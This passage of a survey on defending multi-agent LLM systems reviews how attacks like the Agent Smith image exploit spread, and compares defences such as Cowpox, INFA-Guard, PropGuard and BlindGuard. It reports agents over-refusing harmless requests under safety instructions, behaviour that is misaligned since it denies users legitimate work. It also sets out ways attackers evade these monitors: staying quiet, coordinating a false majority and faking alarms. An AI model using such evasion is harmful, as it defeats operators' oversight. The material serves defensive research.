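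A network can also help an attacker learn. If 50 agents share a model and a defence, the attacker can make 50 attempts at once and reuse whatever wording works. Defenders can share what they learn too. A rule that *Self-Evolving Defense* derives from one agent's failure could protect every agent that uses the same library, but if an attacker planted a false rule, it would reach them all.

Timing matters more in a network because the damage grows while the defender works on a repair. Majumdar and Chavan's game assumes that each hour of compromise is worth the same to the attacker. Suppose instead that the number of compromised agents grows at a continuous rate $h$ until one repair cleans them all, and that the attacker's gain grows with it. The expected gain from a compromise rises from $v/\mu$ to $v/(\mu-h)$, and deterrence now requires

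$$m(\mu-h) \ge \frac{vr}{c_A}.$$

In the numerical example, rates of 2 for both discovery and repair were just enough to stop attacks. If $h = 0.5$, the left-hand side falls from 4 to 3 and attacking becomes worthwhile again. The defender could restore deterrence by raising the repair rate to 2.5, or by containing the attack so that it stops growing during repair. If $h$ reached the repair rate, only the size of the network would limit the expected gain.

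## Defences that act while an attack is spreading

Once an attack gets past the first agent, the defender has to treat compromised agents faster than they compromise others. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, describe this race for agents that talk in random pairs. In each round, half of the agents pick an image from their own albums, show it to an agent in the other half and ask a question about it. If $p_t$ is the share of agents compromised in round $t$, then

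$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\,p_t(1-p_t) - \gamma\,p_t,$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that a compromised agent passes the attack to a clean agent it questions, and $\gamma$ is the chance that a compromised agent recovers in a given round. The one half is there because only the agents asking questions pass the attack on. The attack persists if $\beta/2$ is greater than $\gamma$, which is the same as a reproduction number above 1.

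The tests use Agent Smith, a 2024 attack. The attacker alters an image so that an agent searching its album nearly always picks it and the model then produces harmful text. The agent that receives the image stores it and soon picks it too. With 128 agents, four of them compromised at the start, the attack controlled 47–55% of agents in round 8 and 97–100% in round 16. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the equation gives 51% and 99%, so it describes the undefended spread well.

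### What a late response costs

Suppose the defender does nothing for a few rounds and then cleans up 90% of compromised agents per round. Cleaned agents can be compromised again, and the last column counts every compromise, including repeats.

| Rounds before the response | Agents compromised by then | Total compromises by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 19 | 38 |
| 8 | 66 | 104 |

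At first, every two rounds of delay roughly double the total. A quick response also has to be strong enough. If the defender cleaned up only 40% of compromised agents per round, the attack would level off at 20% of the network, or about 26 agents, even if cleanup began immediately.

### A cure that spreads like the attack

A defender may control only a few of the agents, for example when the rest run on other people's phones. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for this case. Each agent the defender controls has an inspector, a model that checks the agent's answers for harmful content. When the inspector finds a harmful answer, the agent makes a "cure" by altering either the attacker's image or a harmless one. The album search ranks the cure slightly above the attacker's image, so other agents pick the cure and pass it on, but agents respond to it normally.

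Wu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the infection dies out if the cure converts compromised agents faster than the attack converts cured ones. They tested four defending agents in a network of 128, all running LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that reads images and text. The share of agents compromised at one time peaked at 55–78%, then fell to about 3% or less by round 50. Without the defence, 94–99% of agents were compromised at round 50.

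The cure came too late to protect most agents, since 84–92% had been compromised at some point by round 32. That may be acceptable if the harm is a rude answer, but not if a single compromise can leak a customer database. Using 16 curing agents instead of four lowered the peak share of compromised agents to about 40%, because one of the curing agents met the attack sooner.

The inspector doesn't have to be very accurate, because a missed image usually reappears and the inspector can catch it then. When it judged each output once, it missed harmful outputs in 12.5% of test cases and raised false alarms in 2.8%.

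Cowpox barely changed the quality of answers in a network that was not under attack. Once a cure image is spreading, however, agents keep choosing it over their other images. Ma and colleagues found that, over 64 rounds, the images picked by protected agents had only 41–60% of the normal variety.

### Checking each agent before it speaks

Ma and colleagues' defence, foresight-guided purification, deletes the attacker's image instead of outcompeting it. Before talking to anyone, each agent simulates conversations with itself, playing four characters. A clean agent picks varied images and produces varied text, whereas a compromised one keeps picking the same image. The defence treats an agent as compromised if its image variety and text variety both fall below thresholds measured on clean systems.

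The treatment depends on how recent the infection seems. If the agent's simulated conversations have just changed sharply, the defence deletes the agent's newest image and chat record. Otherwise, it splits the album in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting any part that looks infected until that part has three images or fewer, then deletes it.

In the main tests, at most 5.5% of agents were ever compromised. In most settings none were, because the defence removed the planted images before the first conversation. With Cowpox, 94–100% of agents were compromised at some point in the same tests. The defence also kept infections at zero on three other models, but the comparison figures for two of these models are identical in every column, so the two results may not be separate evidence.

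This protection doubles the running time and requires every agent to take part. The check also wrongly flags 6–7% of clean agents. If four of 128 agents are compromised, that is about eight false alarms. If every agent ran the check in every round, a clean agent would be flagged about four times in 64 rounds. In a separate test where most agents were infected, the treatment removed 98% of the attackers' images but also deleted about a fifth of the harmless ones.

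### Finding the source

When agents exchange only text, defenders need other signs of infection. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents the attacker controls from agents they have misled. If a defender removes only the attacker's agents, the misled ones keep spreading the false answer. In the paper's tests, the success rate of tool attacks was 30% higher when only the attacker's agents were treated than when both groups were.

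INFA-Guard detects infected agents with a neural network that takes in the agents' replies, how those replies have changed and who talks to whom. It also uses the fact that an infection has to come from a neighbour. If an agent looks infected but all its neighbours look clean, either the alarm is false or the defence has missed an infected neighbour. INFA-Guard replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of a trusted agent and has an LLM correct the replies of misled agents. This added 7% to the text the models read and 9% to the text they wrote.

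Copying a trusted agent works when all agents do similar jobs, but in the four-agent company, replacing the mail worker with a copy of the reviewer would leave nobody to answer emails.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, trace the route of the attack in more detail. Their defence draws a graph with a point for each agent in each round:

1. A quick scorer rates how suspicious each reply looks.
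2. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, starts from the most suspicious points and follows messages backwards and forwards, deciding at each step where to look next or whether to stop.
3. An LLM decides which of these points are harmful and whether the trouble came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.
4. The defence repairs the earliest harmful points and reruns the steps that depended on them.

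Repairing suspicious points matters for ordinary work. When Yan and colleagues cut them off instead, the share of tool-attack tasks in which most agents resisted the attack fell from 97% to 87%. Rerunning steps can correct an answer but can't undo an email or payment that has already been sent.

### Attacks the defender has never seen

INFA-Guard and PropGuard learn from labelled examples of attacks, whereas *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) learns only from records of normal work. It turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, adds random noise to some of these lists to imitate compromised agents, and trains a neural network to tell the altered lists from the unaltered ones. When deployed, BlindGuard gives each agent a score that rises the more its behaviour differs from that of the group, and cuts off the three agents with the highest scores.

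The main tests of all three defences used GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the share of agents giving wrong or malicious output after three rounds, first without each defence and then with it. In a random network, agents are linked at random.

| Defence and network | Misleading prompts | Tool attacks | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFA-Guard, random | 59% → 23% | 68% → 2% | 38% → 6% |
| PropGuard, random | 45% → 18% | 48% → 7% | 46% → 8% |
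| PropGuard, star | 56% → 21% | 41% → 9% | 34% → 5% |
| BlindGuard, random | 42% → 30% | 40% → 18% | 25% → 7% |
| BlindGuard, star | 50% → 22% | 44% → 13% | 26% → 10% |

The rows come from different set-ups, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. In Yan and colleagues' tests of INFA-Guard, tool attacks still compromised 18–20% of agents, compared with the 2% that Zhou and colleagues report. All three defences helped least against misleading prompts, perhaps because a plausible wrong answer looks much like an ordinary mistake.

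Both trained defences also worked on networks they had not been trained on. PropGuard was trained only on random networks but did about as well on chains, trees and stars. INFA-Guard worked on 50 agents without retraining, cutting the share of affected agents from 17% to 9%, although the attack spread less there even without the defence.

G-Safeguard, an earlier defence that learns from labelled attacks, usually beat BlindGuard when it was trained and tested on the same kind of attack. When it was trained only on misleading prompts and then tested on poisoned memories, 11–19% of agents were affected, compared with 7–13% under BlindGuard. In this test, BlindGuard did better on chains, trees and stars, and the two tied on random networks.

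### Attackers who anticipate the response

All five defences are fixed policies that react, so an attacker who knows how they react can plan around them.

| Defence | What it reacts to | Needs examples of attacks? | Did the tested attacker respond to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowpox | Harmful answers seen by a few agents | No | Yes, once |
| Foresight-guided purification | Loss of variety within one agent | No | No |
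| INFA-Guard | Replies and links across the network | Yes | No |
| PropGuard | Messages, memories and tool results over time | Yes | No |
| BlindGuard | Difference from the other agents | No | No |

In the Cowpox test, the attacker obtained the cure in round 65 and altered it to rank even higher. The new image spread, but peaked lower than the first. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the defender has an easier task, because an attacker's image must both rank highly and cause harm, while a cure only has to rank highly. They conclude that every such attack has a cure. However, an attacker can make more than one new image, and each spreads freely until a curing agent detects it.

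An attacker can also lengthen the delay by keeping the attack quiet. Cowpox's inspector looks for harmful answers, and in INFA-Guard's training data an agent is labelled infected only when its behaviour goes from good to bad. A quiet attack can still spread, as the OpenClaw worm did through agents that blocked its command. In the earlier example, an attacker who stays quiet for eight rounds already controls 66 agents when the response begins. The persuader who answers honestly until the trust scores are set uses a similar tactic.

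Foresight-guided purification raises an alarm only if both images and text lose their variety, so an attacker could evade detection by keeping just one of them varied, perhaps by planting several different images. Ma and colleagues did not test this.

BlindGuard treats the agents that differ most from the rest as attackers. Suppose four of six agents have accepted a false claim and two have not, and that replies are identical within each group and completely different between groups. Each misled agent's reply then matches four of the six, counting its own, while each honest agent's reply matches only two. A defence that relied on similarity alone would cut off the honest agents first. BlindGuard also considers the links between agents, but it still scores each agent by how far it differs from the rest, so it needs to act before the attack misleads most of the agents.

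Several compromised agents could deliberately create such a majority. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) introduces attackers that read one another's replies in each round and choose whether to support an ally or add a new false argument. Earlier tests mostly used attackers that worked separately or followed a preset plan, so defences that succeeded in those tests may not work against attackers that coordinate in this way.

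### The price of wary agents

Another way to shorten the delay is to make every agent suspicious from the start. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured the drawbacks of doing this. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one agent a message intended to make its robot cause an explosion. They tested each defence 36 times on each of five OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier.

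One study compared adding safety instructions to each agent's prompt with giving each agent a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. Both defences had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns others or works against the attack. The study separately tested how often agents followed unusual but harmless instructions.

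| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instructions | 87% | 52% |
| Active instructions | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

The instructions made agents much less cooperative. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion but followed only 17% of harmless requests, down from 92%. The instructions also made explosions more common with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the share of runs without one fell from 86% to 67%.

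The vaccines gave similar protection with almost no measured loss of cooperation. However, following odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and the attacks were simple and did not adapt to the defences. An attacker who knew about the active vaccine could imitate the warnings it encourages agents to send.

### False alarms as a weapon

Isolating an agent, whether or not it has been attacked, stops its work, which may be what the attacker wants. *OTora* (2026) studies attacks that stall an agent by making it reason for too long. One defence stops any agent that uses far more reasoning than normal. At the looser of two settings, it cut the attack success rate from 87% to 58% but also stopped 28% of normal tasks. The stricter setting cut the rate to 38%, but nearly half of normal tasks failed.

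BlindGuard's tests cannot properly measure how often the defence isolates clean agents, because there were always exactly three attackers and the defence always isolated three agents. With the same setting, it would isolate at least two clean agents if there were only one attacker, and three if there were none. A practical version would need a threshold below which it isolates no agents.

An attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately, for example by planting text that looks like an attack but does nothing. Suppose that the mail worker is compromised on 5% of jobs, and that leaving it in place then costs the company 10. Isolating it costs 2 in lost work. An alarm goes off for 90% of compromised agents and 5% of clean ones. After an alarm, the chance that the agent is compromised is

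$$\frac{0.045}{0.045+0.0475} \approx 49\%,$$

well above the 20% at which isolation is worth its cost. Isolating the worker after every alarm reduces the average loss per job from 0.50 to about 0.24.

If the attacker also sets off alarms on a further 13% of jobs, when the mail worker is clean, the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 20% and the average loss rises back to 0.50. The defence then no longer has any value, even though its detector is as accurate as before on ordinary inputs. If the attacker fakes more alarms than that, the company does better by ignoring all alarms, which lets real attacks through.

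A better detector would help, and so would a treatment that causes a smaller loss. If correcting a reply loses the company 0.2 and works as well as isolation, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of compromise is above 2%. Even if the attacker set off an alarm on every clean job, the chance that an alarm was real would be about 4.5%, so the company could treat every alarm and lose about 0.25 per job.

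When an attacker can provoke alarms, the defender has a reason to prefer the repairs in INFA-Guard and PropGuard to BlindGuard's isolation. But correcting an agent's reply may leave the attacker's instruction in its memory, where it can influence the agent again. The defender then has to clean the memory as well, and may still need to isolate the agent while doing so.
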